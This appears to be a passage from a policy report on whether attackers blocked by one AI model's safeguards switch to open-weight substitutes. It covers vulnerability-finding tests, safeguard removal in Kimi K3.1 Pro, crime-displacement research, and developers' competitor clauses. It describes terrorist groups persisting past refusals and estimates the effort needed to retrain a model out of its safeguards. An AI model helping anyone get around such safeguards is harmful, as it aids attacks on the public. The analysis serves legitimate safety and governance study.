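The biggest public argument about substitutes in cybersecurity began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. If cheaper models could already find the same flaws, restricting access would barely hinder attackers, but it would still deny most defenders a useful tool.

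Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of the capability was already available. Fort works at AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder. One model identified the whole problem, and another classified the code as safe.

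AISLE gave the models the faulty function and some background on how the program used it, whereas Mythos had to find the function first. Fort says the experiments don't show open models discovering and exploiting such a flaw from start to finish. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* says that people who cited the result often ignored this limit.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep tested how much the hint mattered by giving five models either the whole file that contained a flaw or just the faulty function, eight times each. Three of the models were closed, and Semgrep classified the other two as open.

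When given the whole file, no model reliably found either flaw. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 identified the right function as its main finding in two of eight attempts, and the better open model, Qwen 3.6-plus, mentioned it once in passing. When given only the function, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 explained how the flaw worked every time, and Qwen did so in six of eight attempts. Even the whole-file test gave the models a large hint by starting them in the right file, since a big program can have hundreds of thousands of files.

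Closed models also failed, so the result doesn't show that open models in particular were behind. It suggests that Mythos could do something in April that no widely available model could do reliably. But Semgrep didn't test Mythos, so these results don't show how often Mythos would have succeeded in eight attempts.

A cheap model can search all of the code, and Fort recommends this to defenders, but false alarms are a problem. When AISLE gave six models a corrected version of the FreeBSD function, three still reported a flaw in all three attempts, and only one was right every time.

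Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw, and a cheap model always flags that one but also flags half of the safe ones. At ten minutes per warning, checking the false alarms would take about 830 hours. If the model flagged only 1% of the safe functions, checking them would take about 17 hours. If an attacker's alternative is a cheap model, most of the work may be checking its answers.

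A model that can write a working attack can use it to confirm that a flaw it reported is real. Mythos' clearest advantage was in writing such attacks. Fort found that none of the smaller models reproduced the inventive step in Mythos' attack on FreeBSD, though several proposed other approaches that AISLE didn't test. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second attempt to match Mythos' results, which also did not rule out that Mythos was better at building attacks.

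Skilled people can make up for some of this. In a reply under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort distinguished the small-model experiments from AISLE's record on real software. AISLE's system has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. This is good evidence that an expert team didn't need Mythos to find serious flaws, but AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so it doesn't show that open models were enough.

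In April 2026, the access limits probably withheld little from an attacker with a team like AISLE's and considerably more from one who could only ask a model to find a flaw. That difference lasted only until November 4, about seven months after Anthropic's announcement, when Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download. This is the open-weight model that UK AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 in simulated networks.

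Whether seven months was enough depends on how fast defenders fix the flaws they find. SaferAI's report quotes British authorities as saying that attacks on a newly fixed flaw often circulate among criminals within a week, because the fix reveals the flaw. As many as a tenth of devices may still lack the fix four months later. Defenders with early access can find flaws quickly, but attackers may use the published fixes to attack anyone who is slow to install them.

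### Weakening the substitute

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an unusual case of a developer deliberately making an open-weight model worse at hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

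AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that AI could accelerate hacking. For an open-weight model, this approach has an advantage over refusals, because people who download the model can train it to stop refusing, but that training doesn't teach it anything it never learned.

The removal eliminated about a sixth of the possible gain over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.5 points) and left the rest. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports large improvements in programming. A model that gets better at understanding and writing software will probably also get better at attacking it, even without examples of attacks.

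How much the lost points would hinder an attacker depends on which tasks the model now fails. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If failures are random, an attacker can try again, and would need about 1.23 attempts per success instead of 1.10, or 12% more. If the model now always fails at the hardest tasks, trying again won't help, and attackers who need those tasks lose much more.

In the earlier worked example, making the substitute 12% slower would lengthen the attack from 160 hours to about 179. The most time an attacker could usefully spend evading safeguards would then rise from 60 hours to about 79. Moonshot's decision could therefore make other companies' safeguards modestly more valuable.

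The release as a whole probably had the opposite effect. An attacker who previously relied on Kimi K3 could now download a model that scored 81% on the same test. K3.1 Pro is safer than the version Moonshot could have released, but it is a much better substitute for a closed model than its predecessor was. UK AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 used the weakened version, which suggests that the model was still a very capable hacking tool after the removal.

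The removal may also have made the model less useful to defenders, who write working attacks to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. Attackers may be able to reverse the removal. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reviewed the announcement in October, before the weights were public, when nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures. With the weights available, researchers can measure how much time, money and attack data it takes to train the model back up to 90.5%. That is the evasion cost of Moonshot's safeguard, and only one person has to do the retraining before sharing the result.

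## Do blocked attackers switch to something else?

An open-weight model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro gives blocked attackers an alternative, but we can't tell from its existence alone how many switch to it. The share who switch matters a lot. In the worked example, a very strong safeguard could prevent 45 successes, minus two for every ten percentage points of attackers who switch. Analysts of AI misuse have mostly assumed a value for this share, while economists and criminologists have been trying to measure the equivalent for terrorism and ordinary crime since at least the 1990s.

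### Metal detectors and hijackings

US airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings afterwards, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler suspected that this was only part of the effect. They expected terrorist groups to economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, so a group that found hijacking too difficult would switch to a similar kind of attack.

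Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly data on different types of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They combined two statistical methods. Intervention analysis predicts the number of attacks of one type from its own past values and a variable d, which is zero before a policy starts and one afterwards. Here is an invented example, in which h is the number of hijackings in quarter t:

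h(t) = 8 + 0.5 × h(t − 1) − 6 × d(t)

The policy cuts hijackings from a steady 16 a quarter to 10 in the first quarter, then to 7 and 5.5, and eventually to about 4, so the method separates the immediate effect from the lasting one. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had already used it to compare four policies, including embassy security and the 1986 US strike on Libya, and found that metal detectors worked best.

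An equation for hijackings alone can't show what would-be hijackers did instead. Vector autoregression, the other method, uses one equation for each type of attack, and each equation includes past values of every type. An analyst can then add the policy variable to see which types fell and which rose after the detectors were installed.

Enders and Sandler found that hijackings and attacks involving diplomats fell, while other kinds of attack increased. Some types of attack replaced each other, but others rose and fell together, so blocking one of those could also reduce another. According to the US National Science Foundation, which funded some of the research, Sandler concluded that a shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have reduced the number of incidents but increased the harm to people.

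The design has no comparison group without metal detectors, so the estimate can include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. In February 1973, for example, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers. A research summary from Public Safety Canada says that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but only that displacement to other attacks, such as assassinations, may have occurred. The summary found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

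### Does preventing a crime just move it?

Criminologists have many more cases to study. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier without trying to change what offenders want. Better locks are one example, and a safeguard on an AI model works in a similar way.

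Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 checked for side effects, making 574 observations in total. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, they found the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell among targets that the measure didn't protect. One possible reason is that offenders don't know exactly where a new measure applies, so they avoid the whole neighbourhood.

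The 26% is the share of observations with signs of displacement, but an analyst of AI safeguards needs the share of blocked offenders who switched. A study in which five of 100 prevented burglaries moved to the next street would count the same as one in which 90 did. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. It also says that many of the studies had weak designs, and that most didn't allow a comparison between the displaced crime and the crime prevented. In the 13 studies that did, the displaced crime tended to be smaller than the crime prevented.

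These measures mostly covered small areas, so offenders might have moved beyond the areas researchers checked. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas and also found that displacement was uncommon.

Given this research, it is hard to defend assuming by default that every blocked attacker will switch, and AI researchers can borrow its methods. But it can't be used to estimate what share of blocked AI users will switch, because switching between AI models can be much easier than switching between crimes. A burglar has to learn a new street, while someone refused by a chatbot may only have to open another website. Many burglars also act on opportunity, whereas a group that has planned an attack for months is more like the organisations Enders and Sandler studied and may be more willing to look for another method.

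Diffusion of benefits could happen with AI too. Someone refused by one model might wrongly assume that other models are just as strict, or that the police are now watching, and give up. These people would be almost impossible to find in the data.

### What attackers did after refusals

Few attackers have described what they did when a model refused to help. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich carried out 57 interviews with 27 people from the movement's two main factions. The interviewees named the AI tools ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

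The former members said these tools sometimes refused requests about weapons and attack planning, but they called the refusals manageable. Trained users kept trying, asked outside contacts for help, and moved to another account if they lost one. Both factions had units that handled AI questions for commanders and held accounts and paid subscriptions with several companies.

This is good evidence that organised attackers persist after a refusal. But much of what the interviewees described was getting around the same safeguards, which an analyst should count as part of the effort of evasion. The units already had accounts with other companies, so they could easily have switched, but HSToday doesn't report how often a refusal from one model led them to another.

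The study also doesn't claim that the attacks would have been impossible without AI. One former member said the group's bombs had been smaller before it used AI. If every model had refused to help, the group would probably have kept attacking with smaller bombs, which would have done less harm. The accounts cover training sessions between 2023 and 2025, and the study didn't assess whether the same people could get past the latest safeguards.

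OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on misuse show more about what attackers do on the companies' own services than about where they go next. The Takaichi operators' likely use of Chinese models could be a switch, or they may have been using those models all along. OpenAI also found that some attackers use several models for different parts of their work. When one model refuses, these attackers may rely more on another they already use rather than switching to a new one. Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts helps describe the people Anthropic caught, but it doesn't show how many of them carried on elsewhere.

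In the clearest switch described so far, defenders responding to the Hugging Face break-in used a Chinese open model after other models declined to help. We know the order of events because the defenders had no reason to hide it.

Much of the rest of the debate relies on inference. Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, argues that companies' restrictions won't work in the long term because people will be able to use smaller, cheaper open models. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* suggests that a blocked group might instead go back to methods it already knows, because terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Neither argument is based on observing what people did after a model refused them.

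Juelich cites a November 2026 report in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An attacker refused by one model could plausibly get help from another. But the investigators were testing what was possible, and real attackers might give up sooner or never try a second model.

### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

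Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on November 24, 2026, had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency described many recent attackers as combining software built for authorised security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers illicitly sell access to an API, the connection through which other software uses a model.

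The developer of a closed model can't control the open models that attackers may use instead. But someone who buys illicit access to a closed model is still using that model, so its filters may still apply even though the buyer has avoided an identity check or a ban. Tighter account controls will therefore achieve more if most attackers buy resold access than if most use open models. The NCSC's statement doesn't give the proportion of attackers who use each.

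It also doesn't show that the attackers had tried a well-guarded model first. They may have chosen open models because they were cheap or worked well with the attack software. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets were selling modified models and AI hacking services. These markets suggest demand, but some customers may never have had an account with a leading AI company.

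It is also unclear how much these attackers would have lost without AI. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It said the AI-driven tools were faster, more thorough and cheap to run at scale. Without them, an attacker could presumably still have exploited many of the same weaknesses, but against fewer organisations.

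The timing of the rise is also difficult to interpret. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the surge in software fixes. On November 3, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Victims may have taken weeks to discover and report break-ins, or the statements may refer to different measures. In early November, an analyst might have concluded that the summer's open releases had had no effect.

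The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4 can't have started a rise that began in September. Earlier open models could have contributed, but so could better attack software.

### A forecast of the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a much more serious attack. It makes nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. In an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Stephen Casper defines a major attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

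An attack with a well-guarded closed model would count against this forecast. But even if the forecast came true, it wouldn't show that attackers switch. Attackers might try a strict model first and then move to a weaker one, but the same result could occur if each attacker tried only one model and only those who chose a weak one succeeded. In the second case, stronger safeguards on any of the models would stop some attackers even if the other models stayed weak.

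Investigators could tell these cases apart by recovering the attackers' earlier requests, including those that models refused. Juelich also co-wrote the study, so the study isn't fully independent of the Boko Haram research.

### People who disappear from the data

A company sees only the people who use its own services. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do. Someone who gives up after a refusal and someone who switches to an open model also look the same to the company, because both stop using their accounts.

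Suppose a company bans 100 attackers, and 20 return with new accounts while 80 disappear. The share who switched to another model could be anywhere from 0%, if all 80 gave up, to at least 80%, if they all moved to one. In the worked example, a very strong safeguard prevents 45 successes if nobody switches and 29 if 80% do. The company can't tell from its own records which figure is closer to the truth.

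Incident reports and interviews with attackers are biased in the other direction, because people who quit before doing any harm rarely appear in police files or victims' reports. Suppose 70 of 100 blocked attackers give up and 30 switch, and investigators later catch five of the 30. All five will have switched, even though only 30% of the blocked attackers did. The NCSC's evidence has this bias too, since it starts with attacks that took place.

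### Measuring the share who switch

Developers could start with groups that security companies already track. When one developer bans a group, it could ask other developers to look for that group over the next three months, using technical details that it already shares with them or could legally share. Researchers would also record whether the group's attacks slowed compared with those of similar, unbanned groups. The search would give a minimum figure for switching, because private use of an open model would usually stay hidden. It would also provide little information about lone novices, because nobody is tracking them.

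The release of a major open model allows a before-and-after comparison like Enders and Sandler's. If attackers leave a closed model for the new one, suspicious requests to the closed model should fall as attacks that use the open model rise. Before the release, researchers would need to choose what to measure and over what period. They would also need to allow for late reports from victims. Several releases close together would make it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

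A similar comparison works when a developer strengthens a safeguard. Criminologists use a measure called the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in crime near a protected area with the change inside it, after adjusting both for the general trend. Applied to AI, it might use these invented monthly figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using the guarded model | 200 | 110 |
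| Attacks using other models | 100 | 154 |
| Attacks in a comparison group that the safeguard couldn't affect | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Attacks using the guarded model fall from 20% of the comparison figure to 10%, and those using other models rise from 10% to 14%:

(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.4

Attacks using other models therefore offset 40% of the reduction. This is a share of attacks, not attackers, so one very active attacker could account for much of it. The number of attacks using other models is the hardest figure to obtain, because victims often can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used. Investigators can sometimes find out from a seized computer or an attacker's exposed server.

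Interviews could cover people who are missing from technical records. Researchers could ask each person about the last time a model refused to help them and what they did next, since a specific occasion is easier to recall accurately than a general habit. The researchers would have to look for people who gave up as well as those who carried on, perhaps among former members of armed groups and people convicted of planning attacks that never happened. Interviewees may still exaggerate their skill or hide undiscovered crimes.

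Even a small survey would narrow the estimate. If 14 of 27 randomly chosen attackers said they had switched to another tool, the estimated share would be 52%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 69%. In the worked example, that interval would narrow the range for successes prevented from 25–45 to 31–38. But real interviewees would be far from a random sample. In Boko Haram, specialist units chose the AI tools for everyone else, so 27 members might be describing the decisions of only a few people.

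Such interviews also take a long time to arrange. Juelich says in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the research was possible only after almost a decade of work on the group. A developer that wants evidence about switching within months will have to rely mainly on tracking banned groups and comparing attacks before and after a release.

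## How do company policies and laws take substitutes into account?

Developers and governments have had to write rules about substitutes before anyone has measured how many blocked attackers switch to a substitute. To see how those rules would work, suppose a company sells access to a closed model with a biology filter that is very hard to evade. A rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores slightly higher on general tests, is just as useful for an attack, and has no effective safeguards.

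In the worked example, an attack takes 100 hours with either model. If all 100 attackers can use the open model, 50 succeed whether or not the company keeps its filter. If only 40 can use it and there is no other substitute, 23 succeed with the filter and 50 without it. Whether the company may relax the filter depends on which rules it follows.

### OpenAI's four conditions

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI decides whether a model needs strong biological safeguards by asking whether it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so a rival's release can't change the answer. But OpenAI can take rivals into account when it decides how strong the safeguards must be.

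If another company develops or releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

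The fourth condition offers little protection in the test case, because even a filter that takes an hour to evade is more protective than no filter. Suppose OpenAI weakened its filter so that evading it took only 20 hours. OpenAI would still meet the fourth condition, but if 40% of attackers could use the open model, the number of successes would rise from 23 to 44. The second condition ought to rule this out. However, the clause requires OpenAI to share evidence only for the fourth, so outsiders might never see the estimate of switching that the decision depends on.

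The fourth condition is more useful when the rival has some safeguards. If a rival's filter takes 20 hours to evade, OpenAI can't go below that, and if the rival later improves its filter to 60 hours, OpenAI would presumably have to exceed 60 again. The condition stops companies from undercutting each other, but several could still lower their safeguards to just above the weakest company's level.

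OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's dangerous model could therefore lead the group to judge weaker safeguards sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement, and it's unclear whether the four conditions would then apply. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

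After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework. It was still using the framework in September, when it rated a model called Astra as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. In tests of attempts to evade safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI justified the planned release by the strength of Astra's safeguards and did not base its case on other developers having weaker ones.

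### What changed in Anthropic's policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary, whatever competitors did.

The promise always had an exception, as Williams and Freund point out. The original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, a much broader exception in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

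Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that situation. That is true in the test case if every attacker can use the open model, but not if only 40% can. OpenAI's clause at least requires the company to check.

Version 3 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong requirements for future models and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

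In the test case, the new policy is stricter than the old one. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with known biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. These include filters at least as robust as the first ones it introduced for this purpose. The change mostly affects more dangerous models. Once a model can replace scarce weapons specialists, Anthropic doesn't promise to follow its own recommendations if its competitors don't.

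An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to competitors. Two of its commitments cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.
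- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

If the open model in the test case were also highly capable, Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead, so the first commitment wouldn't apply. The second wouldn't apply either, because it depends on every competitor having strong safety measures. A single careless release could therefore end both duties to delay. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so in cases its commitments don't cover.

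Anthropic's policy requires a report if the company considers the industry's total risk high but decides to proceed partly because its own marginal risk is low. The report must describe what Anthropic knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also approve it.

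Williams and Freund regret the loss of the pause commitment, which made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. But they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Under the old policy, burdensome requirements gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. The exception also gave it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The second incentive remains, because Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead. Williams and Freund would like the company to push harder for regulation, commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, and require board approval to deploy models above a certain capability level.

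### Meta and Google

Meta's 2025 framework used a "but for" test, which made its main threshold depend on rivals' models. Meta has moved away from that test in the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A model is now high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to catastrophe, even if another model could do the same. Meta must then reduce the risk to a moderate level before deployment, so the filter in the test case would have to stay.

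The older test is still one way for a model to be rated critical, the highest level. Meta also uses a pre-AI baseline, covering only outcomes that attackers couldn't achieve with existing tools if they didn't have general-purpose AI. It tests comparable models from other companies and publishes the results for context, but doesn't use them to set the threshold. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to deploy.

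Meta gives an example of a fixed standard for biology, in which the model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests on a test of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical evasion methods. These thresholds don't change when a rival releases a model, but they are a poor guide to how much effort evasion takes. A model could meet the 40% threshold while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the dangerous questions, and an attacker who got a refusal could try another method.

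Williams and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which allowed the company to adjust its recommended levels of security against weight theft if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Lowering those levels makes sense when an attacker can download an equally good model, because stealing the closed one would gain them little. But this doesn't justify removing a biology filter, which also stops people who can't run the open model.

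Google DeepMind also argued that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless all relevant companies adopt them. The company published version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall, but one that leaves the framework reliant on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

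### GovAI's doubts about competitor clauses

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues at GovAI, a research centre, found that at least six of them referred to competitors' models. To use such a comparison properly, a company has to establish three things:

- The rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold.
- The rival's safeguards are weaker.
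- Lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

A developer can easily get any of the three judgements wrong. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections while still unsure whether the model needed them, and a company knows far less about a rival's model than about its own. If a developer were 80% sure of each judgement, and the three were independent, it would have a 51% chance of being right about all of them.

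Mistakes about rivals may also tend to favour relaxing safeguards. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities, or overlooks some of the rival's safeguards, will wrongly conclude that relaxing its own would do no harm. Competitive pressure gives it a motive to make both mistakes.

Even accurate comparisons could weaken safety standards across the industry. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly, if one careless release leads several companies to lower their safeguards at once, or gradually, as small increases in risk add up. They also warn that some harms grow with the number of users. If a rival's chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a company that matches its weak safeguards exposes more people to the same danger. The argument that attackers can go elsewhere doesn't apply to people who never meant to cause harm. OpenAI would adjust its safeguards only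 in the capability area where the rival's model is dangerous, which reduces this problem.

A company that relaxes its safeguards may also face lawsuits. Having already recognised a risk and guarded against it, the company will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues conclude that nobody should accept comparisons with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion.

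### California's baseline leaves out other AI models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model's expert-level help with a biological weapon will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

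The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). A textbook therefore counts as an alternative, but a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model doesn't. In the test case, the developer can't use the open model's identical answers to argue that its own model's answers fall outside the law.

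This is a kind of pre-AI baseline, but it shifts as people publish more. It could even come to include AI output if someone posted an open model's instructions on a public website, since a developer might argue that the website was now the source. The words "substantially similar form" also matter, because a model that combines facts from 50 papers into a workable plan has arguably produced something that none of the papers contains. The exclusion also doesn't clearly cover help that goes beyond information, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment failed.

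SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but doesn't specify how strong a safeguard must be. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully include a competitor clause in its framework and use it, though the law makes such a decision easier to see and challenge.

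*Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach. Both documents use the same 2021 baseline for biological help to novices. Under the newer framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard under the four conditions, the model would still have to meet that limit.

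### Europe's comparison with safe models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code allows them to skip some steps, such as an independent outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison, and must have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, and have no known differences expected to increase the risk.

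OpenAI's clause depends on whether a rival is more dangerous, whereas this part of the Code depends on whether an acceptable reference model is at least as dangerous as the new one. An open model with serious biological capabilities and no effective safeguards shouldn't qualify as a reference, so it wouldn't help the developer in the test case.

For theft, however, the Code exempts a developer's model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights can be downloaded. The open model in the test case is slightly more capable than the developer's, so the developer could relax its protection against theft. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the EU's rules let a company use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

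### The US export rule that followed open models

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule with a similar exemption. The rule generally required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than almost any model had used at the time. It didn't cover weights that developers had already published, or closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. Each release of a more capable open-weight model would therefore have exempted more closed models.

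The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The rule shows how a government can build a post-AI baseline into law without updating it every few months. The main weakness of this approach is that one open release can remove controls from several companies' models at once.

Europe's security exemption and the US rule both depend on what "less capable" means. If regulators ranked models by general ability, they might exempt a model that is less capable than an open model overall but more useful to someone making a weapon, as the comparison of gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 suggests. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring the open model to be at least as capable in each dangerous area.

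### The test case under each rule

| Rule | Main comparison | Who decides | What the developer may do after the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Tools of 2021 for the threshold, rivals' models for safeguard strength | OpenAI's leadership | Relax the filter if it meets four conditions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Rivals' safeguards | Anthropic | Relax the filter, but acknowledge the total risk and press for regulation |
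| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None for existing biology protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Keep the filter |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security | Google DeepMind | Relax protection against theft |
| Meta, version 2 | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Keep the filter |
| California | Public sources other than foundation models | The developer, with enforcement by the state | Relax the filter only as its published framework allows |
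| EU Code, misuse | Models with acceptable risk | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | Unclear |
| EU Code, theft | Any more capable open-weight model | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office | Relax protection against theft |
| US export rule (rescinded) | The best open-weight model | Commerce Department | Export the weights without the licence |

All the company policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. Anthropic's board, for example, can approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company may therefore keep a strict rule only until it becomes expensive to follow, although California's publication requirement makes it harder to drop the rule quietly.

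Under OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds, a model can count as high-risk even if equally dangerous models are already available. Reflection's "Limited" rating for Beam instead used a baseline that moves as other models become available. This approach decides on safeguards before considering how much total risk is acceptable.

### A race to weaker safeguards, or restrictions that achieve nothing?

If every attacker in the test case can use the open model, Anthropic and Meta would be keeping filters that obstruct biologists and prevent no attacks. If only 40% can, a company that removes its filter allows 27 more successful attacks. A developer that thought these two possibilities equally likely would expect removal to add 13.5 successful attacks. It should remove the filter only if the legitimate work the filter blocks is worth more than preventing that many attacks.

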